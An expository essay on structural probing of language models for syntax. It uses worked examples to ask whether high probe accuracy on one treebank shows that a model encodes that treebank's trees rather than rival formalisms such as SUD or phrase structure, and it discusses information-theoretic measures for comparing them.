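# Does high probe accuracy on a treebank show that a language model encodes that treebank's trees?

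## Trees, treebanks and the structural probe

Syntactic probing is a method for finding grammatical structure inside a language model, a neural network that learns to predict words in text. Researchers run sentences through the model, collect the vectors it computes for each word, and train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a syntactic tree from those vectors. When the probe's trees closely match the trees linguists have assigned to the same sentences, researchers often conclude that the language model encodes their syntax, even though its training text contained no trees.

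*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 160 works that look for linguistic knowledge inside models. It lists Hewitt and Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) among the works that sparked the field. Researchers still use Hewitt and Manning's probe, with small changes, on models far larger than those it was first used on. But linguists do not agree on which tree a sentence has, so it is less clear what a high score establishes.

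### Dependency trees and phrase structure

A dependency tree links the words of a sentence. Each link connects a head to a dependent, which the head governs. Every word has exactly one head except the root, which has none. In *The dog slept in the barn*, the root is *slept*. *Dog* depends on *slept* as its subject, and the first *the* depends on *dog*.

Annotators must choose how to attach the preposition. Universal Dependencies (UD), the formalism behind much recent probing work, links content words directly and attaches function words to them, so *barn* depends on *slept*, while *in* and the second *the* depend on *barn*. Other schemes, such as Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), treat prepositions as heads, so *in* depends on *slept* and *barn* depends on *in*. Linguists can defend either analysis, so the sentence has two competing trees.

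The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the UD tree, *dog* and *slept* are one link apart, *dog* and *barn* are two apart, and the first *the* and *in* are four apart. Distance in the tree can differ sharply from distance in the word string. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion essay to the 2019 paper, illustrates this with *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. The sentence contains the string *the store was out of food*, but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, *chef* is one link from *was*, while *store*, which is next to *was* in the string, is four links away from it.

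A phrase structure tree groups words into nested phrases, as in [[The dog] [slept [in [the barn]]]], instead of linking them to one another. Phrase structure has dominated generative linguistics, while dependency trees belong to a separate tradition that goes back to Lucien Tesnière in the 1950s. Kulmizev and Nivre write in *Schrödinger's tree* (2022) that hardly anyone now disputes that sentences have some hierarchical structure. The phrase *old men and women*, for example, has two readings that depend on how its words are grouped. The dispute is over how to represent the hierarchy. Researchers can convert one kind of tree into another to some degree, but Kulmizev and Nivre describe the conversion as usually heuristic and lossy.

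A treebank is a collection of sentences that annotators have labelled with trees, following one set of guidelines. Probing studies often use two English treebanks. The Penn Treebank contains text from the *Wall Street Journal* with phrase structure trees, which researchers convert by rule into dependency trees. The UD English Web Treebank (UD-EWT) contains 16,622 sentences from blogs and other web pages, which annotators analysed by hand in UD. Researchers call the treebank's tree for a sentence the gold tree, and they score a probe by how closely its output matches the gold trees for sentences not used to train it.

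### How the structural probe works

A language model processes a sentence in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every word or word piece. Hewitt and Manning studied ELMo, a recurrent network, and two sizes of BERT, a transformer. Each hidden state has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and 1,024 in the larger BERT and in ELMo. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, Hewitt and Manning averaged the pieces' vectors.

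No one expects the whole vector to be about syntax, since it also has to carry the word's meaning and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore asked whether some linear map of the vectors exists under which geometry matches the tree. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state of word $i$ and $B$ for a matrix with $k$ rows and as many columns as the hidden state has numbers. The squared distance between two words after the map is

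$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 .$$

Training looks for the matrix $B$ that brings these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$ in the gold trees:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \,\right| .$$

The inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence $s$. Dividing by the squared sentence length keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The language model stays fixed and only $B$ changes. Researchers normally train a separate $B$ for each layer and compare the layers.

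The number of rows $k$ limits how many dimensions the tree can occupy. Hewitt and Manning found no further gain in accuracy beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, so their probe relied on a small part of the vector space. Later studies often fix $k$ at 64.

They also found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, and left open why. One possible reason is geometric. We can give each link in a tree its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and place each word by starting at the root and taking one step of length 1 per link. By Pythagoras' theorem, two words with $n$ links between them then lie at a squared distance of exactly $n$. Plain distances cannot do this in general. In the UD tree above, *slept*, *in* and the second *the* are each one link from *barn* and two links from one another. For plain distances to match, *barn* must be the midpoint between *slept* and *in*, and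 also between *slept* and *the*. But then *in* and *the* fall on the same point, when they should be two units apart. Squared distances avoid this problem for every tree, given enough dimensions, so any commitment to UD or another formalism comes from the gold distances in the training data rather than from the form of the probe.

To get a tree for a new sentence, researchers compute the squared distance between every pair of words and take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. This method returns a tree for any set of vectors, even random ones, so only a close match between that tree and the treebank's tree can be evidence that the model encodes the treebank's tree.

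Distances determine which words are linked but not which of the two is the head. To find the head, Hewitt and Manning trained another probe on depth, the number of links between a word and the root. This probe has its own matrix $B$, trained so that the squared length $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ of each mapped vector approximates the word's depth in the gold tree. The shallower of two linked words is the head.

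Hewitt and Manning knew that the choice of head is contested. In a footnote they called decisions about prepositional phrases, determiners and auxiliaries "somewhat arbitrary", and gave this as one reason to probe for distance instead of headedness, because the hidden states could differ from the treebank on such points and still show roughly the same global structure. Probing for distance only partly solves the problem. In *The dog slept in the barn*, making the preposition the head changes nine of the fifteen distances between words by one link each, and the training loss includes all nine.

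### UUAS and UAS on a toy prediction

Two scores measure agreement with gold trees. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of gold links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring direction. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the correct head. Suppose the UD tree is gold and a probe gives the following squared distances for the example sentence, with the remaining nine pairs all at 1.8 or more.

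| Pair of words | Gold tree distance | Predicted squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| second *the* – *barn* | 1 | 0.8 |
| first *the* – *dog* | 1 | 0.9 |
| *in* – *barn* | 1 | 1.1 |
| *dog* – *slept* | 1 | 1.2 |
| *slept* – *in* | 2 | 1.3 |
| *slept* – *barn* | 1 | 1.5 |

The spanning tree consists of the first five links, which connect all six words. Adding *slept* – *barn* would close a loop. The tree contains four of the five gold links, so UUAS is 80%.

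Computing UAS requires a directed tree. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) combined the distance and depth probes to produce one. Their algorithm makes the word with the smallest predicted depth the root, allows links only from a shallower head to a deeper dependent, and picks the tree with the smallest total predicted distance across its links. Because these links can't form a loop, this is equivalent to attaching each other word to the shallower word with the smallest predicted distance from it. For example, the depth probe might predict depths of 0.1 for *slept*, 1.0 for *dog*, 1.2 for *in*, 1.6 for *barn*, 2.1 for the first *the* and 2.3 for the second.

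| Word | Gold head (UD) | Predicted head | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| first *the* | *dog* | *dog* | yes |
| *dog* | *slept* | *slept* | yes |
| *slept* | none (root) | none (root) | yes |
| *in* | *barn* | *slept* | no |
| second *the* | *barn* | *barn* | yes |
| *barn* | *slept* | *in* | no |

Four of six words have the right head, so UAS is 67%. The link between *in* and *barn* counts as correct for UUAS but as an error for UAS, because its direction is wrong.

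The predicted tree in this example is the sentence's tree under Stanford Dependencies, the older formalism that Hewitt and Manning used as their gold standard in 2019. The same prediction scores 100% on both measures against that standard.

### What the scores have been, and why they do not compare

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested on the Penn Treebank, with its phrase structure trees converted to Stanford Dependencies. They left punctuation out of the scoring. Their best layers gave these results:

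| Model and layer | UUAS | Correlation with gold distances | Root identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1% |

The correlation column shows how well the rank order of predicted distances from each word to the others agrees with that of the gold distances, averaged over sentences of 5 to 50 words. The best baseline, a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, reached a UUAS of 59.8. Hewitt and Manning took the results as evidence that deep models embed entire syntax trees in their vector geometry. They also wrote that capturing most aspects of Stanford Dependencies implies an understanding of English syntactic structure, which is an inference from one formalism to syntax in general.

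These figures come from models that are small and old by present standards. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The best layers reached a UUAS of between 0.56 and 0.67 on the validation part of UD-EWT. These scores are not comparable with BERT-large's 82.5, which was measured on a different treebank with a different formalism. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) went back to the 2019 treebank and formalism and obtained 0.7755 on development data for GPT-2-base, a 2019 model with a little over 100 million parameters. That is higher than any of the 13 newer models scored on UD-EWT, but it would be odd to infer that GPT-2 has a better grasp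 of English syntax than a model two hundred times its size.

Part of the difference may come from the formalism. In the Stanford Dependencies trees that Vigneaux and colleagues scored, 3,783 of the 33,686 links in the development set run from a word to a preposition that depends on it. UD has no such links because it attaches the preposition to its noun. A probe that reproduced the 2019 gold trees perfectly would therefore lose about 11 points of UUAS on this construction alone when scored against UD trees for the same sentences.

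UUAS also depends on the mix of constructions in the text. It pools all links, so it equals the average of the scores for each grammatical relation, weighted by how often the relation occurs, and those scores differ a great deal. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes recovered fixed multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries most reliably and did worst on adverbial clauses, as in *the cookies burned because I forgot them*. Across 42 relations, three properties accounted for about 74% of the variation in BERT-base's scores: how far apart the two words usually are (on a logarithmic scale), how much that distance varies, and how diverse the head words are. A treebank with more short, predictable links will yield a higher UUAS from the same model.

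Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found the same dependence on distance in UD-EWT with probes for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Accuracy also fell with the depth of the head in the tree. For heads ten links below the root, the probe did no better than using the raw hidden states. Diego-Simón and colleagues also had less training data, with 11,827 sentences from UD-EWT after filtering, compared with the 39,831 that the Penn Treebank offers for training a probe.

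Even knowing which treebank a study used is not enough to tell which trees its probe had to match. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Penn Treebank sentences, the same text used in 2019, but with different trees, which were UD trees they had produced with an automatic parser. Where the parser made errors, the probe was trained on those errors and scored as correct for repeating them. The scoring rules also differed, since Agarwal and colleagues left punctuation out of UUAS but included it in training the probe that they scored by UAS.

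UUAS can therefore rank models, or layers of one model, only when everything else stays the same. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) meets this condition by comparing several variants of a model on the same 3,000 Penn Treebank trees, with the same formalism and probe settings. To compare formalisms, one has to keep the model and the sentences fixed and change the trees.

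### Decodable, better than its rivals, used

The toy prediction illustrates an uncertainty that also applies to the large scores. Kulmizev and Nivre ask whether a high UAS on a particular treebank implies that the model encodes those very trees, or whether "alternative, linguistically plausible structures" can "be decoded with comparable accuracy". If they can, the treebank's trees have no special standing among the trees that could be decoded. Kulmizev and colleagues had already warned in 2020 against taking theory-driven annotation for scientific fact. All else being equal, Kulmizev and Nivre prefer methods that presuppose no particular representation. They do not conclude that researchers should give up trees, however, and they accept that methods which do presuppose a representation can yield results that nothing else provides, as long as researchers stay critical of the choice.

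Statements that a model "encodes" or "knows" a treebank's trees run together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a tree is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe recovers it from the hidden states with a stated accuracy. The 2019 scores support this claim for Stanford Dependencies and a linear map. The claim is always relative to the probe. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that a probe cannot settle whether a model has learned some phenomenon, only the proxy question of whether the model encodes it in a form that this probe can extract. Nor would a linear probe's failure show that the tree is absent, since the model might encode it in a form that no linear map can extract.

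A stronger claim is that one kind of tree fits the hidden states better than its rivals do. A high score on one treebank can't show this, because the claim is comparative. Testing it requires at least two sets of trees for the same sentences, the same hidden states, and some assurance that the higher-scoring trees are not simply easier for the probe to predict. Hewitt and Manning tested only one formalism, so their score of 82.5 doesn't show whether a rival would score lower, about the same or higher.

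The strongest claim is that the model uses the tree, so that changing the encoded structure would change the model's later computations. A hidden state can contain information that no later step uses. Vigneaux and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no one had yet proven that models use the syntactic encoding that structural probes detect. Chen and Chin distinguish between effects inside the model and effects on its behaviour. The structure is causally active inside the model if intervening on one hidden state alters others in the way a syntactic theory predicts. Their experiments leave open whether the model's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it assigns to words, also depends on that structure.

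## When two different trees carry the same information

UD and SUD trees differ in many of their links, but a short program can convert most trees of one kind into the other. If the conversion lost no information, hidden states that contained all the information needed for one tree would also contain all the information needed for the other. A claim that a model encodes UD trees rather than SUD trees would then need support other than how much information the hidden states contain.

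### Why linguists defend each kind of tree

The case for SUD is based on distribution, the range of positions in which a word or phrase can occur. Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018), in *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, treat the word that determines a phrase's distribution as its head. *Mary slept* is a sentence but *To Mary slept* is not, and *The boy talked to Mary* is a sentence but *The boy talked Mary* is not. Since *Mary* and *to Mary* never occur in the same positions, the head of *to Mary* must be *to*, not *Mary*. The same reasoning makes the auxiliary the head of *has chosen*, since *chosen* can never replace *has chosen*.

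The test does not settle every case. *Boy* and *the boy* also differ in distribution, and some linguists treat the determiner as the head. Gerdes and colleagues consider this case less clear-cut and keep the noun as head in SUD, as UD does. So a third scheme, with determiners as heads, would also have defenders.

UD's designers chose content words as heads because they vary less across languages than function words do, which makes the trees of different languages more alike. Kulmizev and Nivre give the Finnish sentence *koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta* ("the dog chased the cat from the room"). Finnish has no articles, and the ending of *huoneesta* means "from". In UD, the words for *dog*, *cat* and *room* depend on the verb in both languages. In SUD, the English *room* depends on *from*, which has no separate word in the Finnish sentence.

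Gerdes and colleagues object that a scheme which smooths over such differences is less interesting to linguists who study how languages differ, and that it flattens the hierarchy among function words. They also point out that SUD links tend to be shorter (in UD-EWT, Kulmizev and colleagues found that the average link spans 2.94 words in SUD and 3.13 in UD). They take this as psycholinguistic support for SUD, since speakers seem to keep related words close together to save effort. But they allow that UD may be the better starting point for getting at a sentence's meaning. These reasons concern human languages and their uses, and give no direct grounds for expecting one scheme or the other inside a language model.

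A different kind of evidence supports phrase structure: some strings of words behave as units. In *The dog has chased the cat from the room, and the fox has too*, the reader fills in *chased the cat from the room* after the second *has*, which suggests that those words form a phrase. A phrase structure tree has a node for that phrase, while a dependency tree has only one node per word. *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig, 2026) lists the usual reasons for preferring dependency trees as this simplicity, a more direct mapping to who did what to whom, and a better fit with languages whose word order is free.

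### One sentence in UD and SUD

The sentence *the dog has chased the cat from the room* contains an auxiliary and a preposition, the two kinds of word that UD and SUD most often treat differently in English. In SUD, Gerdes and colleagues make the auxiliary the root and attach the subject to it.

| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD | Same head |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | *dog* | *dog* | yes |
| *dog* | *chased* | *has* | no |
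| *has* | *chased* | none (root) | no |
| *chased* | none (root) | *has* | no |
| *the* | *cat* | *cat* | yes |
| *cat* | *chased* | *chased* | yes |
| *from* | *room* | *chased* | no |
| *the* | *room* | *room* | yes |
| *room* | *chased* | *from* | no |

Only four of the nine words have the same head in both trees (44%), but six of the eight undirected links match (75%). The gap comes from *has* – *chased* and *from* – *room*, which are in both trees but with the direction reversed. UUAS ignores direction, so these links count as matches. The only links that differ under UUAS are *dog* – *chased* and *chased* – *room* in UD, and *dog* – *has* and *chased* – *from* in SUD.

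The trees also have different shapes. The height of a tree is the number of links from the root down to the deepest word. It is 2 in UD and 4 in SUD, where the longest path runs from *has* through *chased*, *from* and *room* to *the*. (If *from the room* is a modifier rather than an argument of the verb, Gerdes and colleagues' rules attach *from* to *has*, which reduces the SUD height to 3 but leaves the counts of shared heads and links the same.) Many words that neither scheme links directly are also different distances apart in the two trees. Of the 36 tree distances in the sentence, 24 differ between UD and SUD. For example, *dog* and *room* are two links apart in UD and four apart in SUD.

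A probe that returned the SUD tree perfectly would therefore score 75% UUAS against the UD tree. A researcher with only UD gold trees could mistake that score for evidence of a fairly good but noisy encoding of UD.

The same arithmetic applies to whole treebanks. Let $s$ be the share of links that two sets of gold trees have in common, and $u$ the probe's UUAS on the first set. The probe misses a share $1-u$ of the first set's links. Even if every missed link is a shared one, the probe still recovers $s-(1-u)$ of the second set's links, so its score there is at least $u+s-1$. A similar count shows that it is at most $1-|u-s|$. With $s=0.75$ and $u=0.80$, the score on the second set is between 55% and 95%. A high score on one formalism therefore guarantees a substantial score on the other, but it doesn't show which score is higher.

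How much the two formalisms overlap depends on the language. The Finnish sentence above has no function words, so its UD and SUD trees have the same links and no probe could tell them apart. The trees can differ more in languages with many prepositions and auxiliaries.

### What conversion keeps and what it loses

Gerdes and colleagues intended SUD to express the same information as UD in another form, and wrote rules to convert treebanks in both directions. To convert UD to SUD, the rules first rearrange coordinations. UD attaches every later item in *A, B and C* to the first, while SUD attaches each item to the one before it. The rules then reverse four relations: auxiliary to verb, copula to predicate, preposition to noun, and subordinating conjunction to clause. Finally, they relabel the links.

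In the example sentence, the reversal puts *has* above *chased* and moves *dog* up to *has*. It also puts *from* above *room* and attaches *from* to *chased* in place of *room*.

The reversal is the hardest step, because UD attaches all of a word's function words directly to it without ranking them. In the Japanese treebanks, one word can have as many as seven function words. SUD requires a ranking because each function word has to govern the next. The conversion rules use a general hierarchy that places subordinating conjunctions above auxiliaries, and tense auxiliaries above voice auxiliaries. Where the hierarchy doesn't settle the order, the function word nearest to the content word becomes the content word's head. UD trees leave out an ordering that SUD trees contain, but the converter can usually restore it from the labels and the word order.

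To measure the loss, Gerdes and colleagues converted 122 UD treebanks to SUD and back, then compared the results with the originals. The median treebank kept 98.8% of its heads, or 94.1% when the label on the link also had to match. Two treebanks kept all their heads, and the worst, for Yoruba, kept 85.0%. Many of the errors arose where annotators had combined labels and parts of speech in unusual ways. Gerdes and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may be somewhat too high, because if both converters wrongly leave a link unchanged, the comparison doesn't detect the error.

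Conversion between phrase structure and dependencies needs more outside help. Take the phrase structure tree

[[the dog] [has [chased [the cat] [from [the room]]]]].

A converter turns the phrase structure tree into a dependency tree by picking one word in each phrase as its head and attaching the heads of the phrase's other parts to that word. The result is exactly the SUD tree if the converter's rules make the auxiliary and the preposition heads, and exactly the UD tree if they make the verb and the noun heads. Because the phrase structure tree doesn't mark heads, it doesn't determine which of the two results.

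In the other direction, a converter can treat each word together with everything below it as a phrase. The SUD tree then yields *the dog*, *the cat*, *the room*, *from the room* and *chased the cat from the room*. The UD tree yields only *the dog*, *the cat* and *from the room*, because *from* and *the* hang directly from *room*, while *dog*, *has*, *cat* and *room* hang directly from *chased*. Neither tree yields *has chased the cat from the room*. A converter can add the missing phrases by rule, such as always grouping an English auxiliary with what follows it and leaving the subject outside, but the grouping then comes from the rule, as the ranking of function words did.

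This does not work for some dependency trees. In languages with flexible word order, a word and everything below it in the tree can be interrupted by other words, so an ordinary phrase structure tree cannot represent them as a group. Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig cite an Ancient Greek treebank, partly of poetry, in which almost 75% of the sentences contain such an interrupted group. These groups are rare in English.

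Two trees can look very different and still express the same analysis if known rules can convert each into the other. They express different analyses where one marks a distinction that can't be recovered from the other tree and the words of the sentence. UD and SUD differ mostly in ways that these rules can convert, and phrase structure differs more from both.

### Why mutual information cannot choose

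Researchers often describe probing as measuring how much information hidden states contain about a linguistic property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the description literally and proposed that probing should estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write $R$ for the hidden states of a sentence and $T$ for its tree, including the words and labels. The mutual information is

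$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to identify the tree before seeing anything, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the average number still needed after seeing the hidden states $R$.

Pimentel and colleagues worked with labels for words and for links, but the definition applies to whole trees just as well. Suppose that $T$ is a UD tree and $T'=g(T)$ is the SUD tree that the conversion rules produce from it, and that the conversion is invertible, so that each SUD tree comes from exactly one UD tree. Then $g$ only renames the possible outcomes. Each SUD tree has the same probability as the UD tree behind it, both before and after someone looks at the hidden states. So $H(T')=H(T)$ and $H(T'\mid R)=H(T\mid R)$, and therefore

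$$I(T';R)=I(T;R).$$

The equality holds for any hidden states, whether the model's vectors perfectly match the structure of the UD tree or that of the SUD tree.

Real conversion is not quite invertible, so the two quantities can differ, but by no more than the uncertainty that remains about one tree once the other is known. That uncertainty is small for UD and SUD in most treebanks. It can be larger for phrase structure, but even then only the distinctions lost in conversion could produce a difference.

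In most structural probing, $T$ contains only the bare links, which don't show which words are auxiliaries and prepositions. The conversion rules need this information. The words of the sentence usually supply it, so if the hidden states identify the sentence, $H(T\mid R)$ and $H(T'\mid R)$ still agree. But $H(T)$ and $H(T')$ may differ because one formalism may produce a greater variety of trees, and that difference would come from the treebanks, not the model. For this reason, Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, warn against comparing raw mutual information across formalisms. They divide it by the most that the hidden states could contain, which gives a share between 0 and 1. With this measure, they found that BERT captures dependency trees more fully than graphs of sentence meaning. The shares could differ because those graphs leave out articles and tense, and so don't carry the same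 information as the trees. If two trees are invertible functions of each other, their shares are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues used the same mathematics to reach a more drastic conclusion, that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, provided that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context. BERT computes the hidden states from the sentence, and processing data can lose information about something else but never add any, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. If the vectors are all distinct, no information is lost either, because one could in principle work backwards from them to the sentence. The same holds for a network with random weights, if its vectors are all distinct.

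By this measure, the hidden states fully contain every set of trees that follows from the words of the sentence, including rival sets. Actual estimates differ because researchers have finite data and imperfect probes. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory BERT must carry more information, but when they estimated information about parts of speech, BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages and 4.2% behind in Turkish. The estimates evidently reflect how hard it is for a probe to extract the information, which is more useful to measure than the amount present.

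### Every tree fits the geometry exactly

The structural probe's geometry doesn't favour some trees over others, because it can represent any tree exactly. If each link is a step of length 1, perpendicular to all the other steps, the squared distance between two words' vectors equals the number of links between them in the tree. If the root is at zero, the squared length of each word's vector also equals its depth, so the distance probe and the depth probe could both reach zero loss.

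In the UD tree of the example, *dog* and *room* are each one step from the root, in different directions, so the squared distance between them is 2. In the SUD tree, *dog* is one step from *has*, and *room* is three steps from *has* in other directions, through *chased* and *from*, so the squared distance is 4. Both arrangements match the distances in their trees exactly, and both need eight dimensions for nine words. The construction also works for a phrase structure tree, if the phrases get their own positions, and for a tree that no linguist would defend, such as one that links each word to the next.

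Within a single sentence, a linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. If the UD root is placed at zero, the other eight words lie in eight independent directions, and a linear map can send eight independent vectors anywhere, including to their positions in the SUD arrangement. (The whole SUD arrangement may have to shift so that *chased* lies at zero, which leaves the distances unchanged.) By the same reasoning, almost any nine hidden states with 768 numbers each can be mapped linearly onto any tree of nine words, so a perfect fit to one sentence is no evidence that the model encodes its tree. The structural probe's scores can discriminate between trees only because the probe has to use one matrix $B$ for thousands of sentences, including sentences not used in training.

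### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract than it is from a plain string of words. They do not try to define ease of extraction. They doubt that counting a probe's layers would be an adequate measure of it, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough.

One definition comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but it is useless to an interceptor who cannot break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer may use, and define the usable information as

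$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$ is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve when it sees the hidden states, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the lowest without them. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct tree. If the family contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can create usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and a language model may do it when it processes a sentence.

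This can distinguish UD from SUD. If the predictors in the family cannot convert one kind of tree into the other, one kind may be usable where the other is not. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

The structural probe nearly fits the definition. It minimises the absolute error of its predicted distances. If we treat each prediction as the peak of a probability curve that falls off exponentially on both sides, the surprise equals the absolute error plus a constant. The probe's loss then corresponds, apart from the weighting of sentences, to $H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$ for a family of linear maps. The loss omits the definition's other term, the uncertainty about the tree without the hidden states, which can matter. In the example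 sentence, guessing 2 for every UD distance gives an average error of 0.83 links without any knowledge of the words. The best constant guess for SUD is 3, with an average error of 1.17. SUD distances vary more because the tree is taller, so a larger loss on SUD need not mean that the hidden states are less informative about it. A fair comparison uses how much the probe reduces the error for each tree, relative to the best constant guess.

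### Description length and Bayesian evidence

Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, but not on how hard that predictor was to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that effort. They imagine that Alice has both the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them, because labels to which the probe assigns high probability take few bits to send. But Bob needs the probe too, so the bits it takes to give it to him count towards the total.

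Voita and Titov measure the total in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, with less precision for weights that matter less. In the online code, she sends the labels in blocks and never sends the weights. The first block is small and uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new block, until Bob has every label. The total stays low if the probe can learn from few examples.

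In a test of the method on part-of-speech tags, probes for two layers of ELMo reached almost the same accuracy, 97.5% and 97.3%, but the online code needed 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second. The variational code gave a similar gap, with 85 and 103 kilobits. Description length can therefore show that tags are easier to extract from one layer than from another, even when probe accuracy is nearly the same.

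The probe has to assign probabilities to trees, which the standard structural probe does not do. The uncompressed code length is the same for every formalism. Nine words have $9^8$ possible rooted trees, about 43 million, so sending one takes about 25 bits. The invented figures below show how an online comparison between UD and SUD might go.

| Sentences in block | Bits per UD tree | Bits per SUD tree | Running total, UD | Running total, SUD |
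|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 12 | 15 | 3,700 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 9 | 9 | 5,500 | 5,800 |
| 400 | 8 | 6 | 8,700 | 8,200 |

UD has the shorter code after 400 sentences, but SUD has the shorter code after 800. The probe learns UD trees faster at first but eventually predicts SUD trees better. Both totals are correct, because ease of extraction depends on how much data the probe gets. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes this dependence in its definition of information by treating the amount of training data as a limit on the observer. Under this definition, processing can increase the information, as it can under Xu and colleagues' measure.

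Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, arrive at a closely related measure from Bayesian statistics. Before seeing any labels, a probe with a given architecture and a given prior over its weights already assigns some probability to every possible set of labels. The probability that it assigns to the actual labels $\pi$ is called the evidence:

$$p(\pi\mid R,P)=\int p(\pi\mid f)\,p(f\mid R,P)\,df .$$

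Here $P$ is the type of probe and $f$ is its outputs. The integral averages over all the outputs a probe of this type might give, weighted by the prior. The actual labels get a low probability from a type that is too simple to produce them, and also from one so flexible that it spreads probability over a vast number of other labellings. The evidence is highest for the simplest type that accounts for the data. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a description length, which is why Immer and colleagues regard the two approaches as equivalent for probabilistic probes.

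Immer and colleagues kept the labels fixed and compared hidden states from different models. Comparing UD with SUD means keeping the hidden states fixed and changing the labels, and the evidence for two different sets of labels is not normally comparable. We can compare it here because the conversion between UD and SUD is nearly invertible, the same property that makes mutual information useless for choosing between them. We can treat the SUD probe as a UD probe that predicts the SUD tree first and then converts it by rule. Both probes then predict the same data, so we can compare their evidence directly. We can also compare their description lengths, since Bob can convert the SUD trees he receives into UD trees without any further message.

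### Why the answer depends on the probe

All of these measures depend on which probes are permitted, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose that for every probe that predicts UD trees, the permitted set also contains one that makes the same prediction and then converts it to SUD, and vice versa. Then the usable information about the two kinds of tree must be equal. Gerdes and colleagues expected something similar of parsers, which are programs trained to predict trees. Earlier parsers did better with function words as heads, but Gerdes and colleagues thought this difference would probably disappear with neural parsers and enough data, because the parsers could learn the conversion rules themselves.

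A restricted family of probes can favour either formalism. Suppose that a linear probe recovers UD trees from a model very accurately and SUD trees less so, and that we then add the UD-to-SUD conversion rules as a fixed last step. The extended probe produces the correct SUD tree wherever the linear probe produced the correct UD tree, except for the few trees that the rules convert wrongly. It has no direct way of producing UD trees, so its results suggest that SUD fits the model better. The extra step makes the probe artificial only by a standard of simplicity that favours linear maps, and that standard needs its own argument. The best available argument is that a linear probe may show whether the information has a form that later parts of the model could easily use. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as an advantage of simple probes.

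Immer and colleagues make the choice of probe less arbitrary by using model evidence to select it. They compared linear probes with networks that had one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and found that linear probes were seldom the best choice for labelling words and links. A comparison limited to linear probes could therefore mislead. But researchers still choose the candidate probes and the prior, and different choices could change the ranking. Kulmizev and colleagues found that BERT and ELMo fit UD better than SUD in most of the languages they tested, but that result applies to the structural probe and the amount of training data they used.

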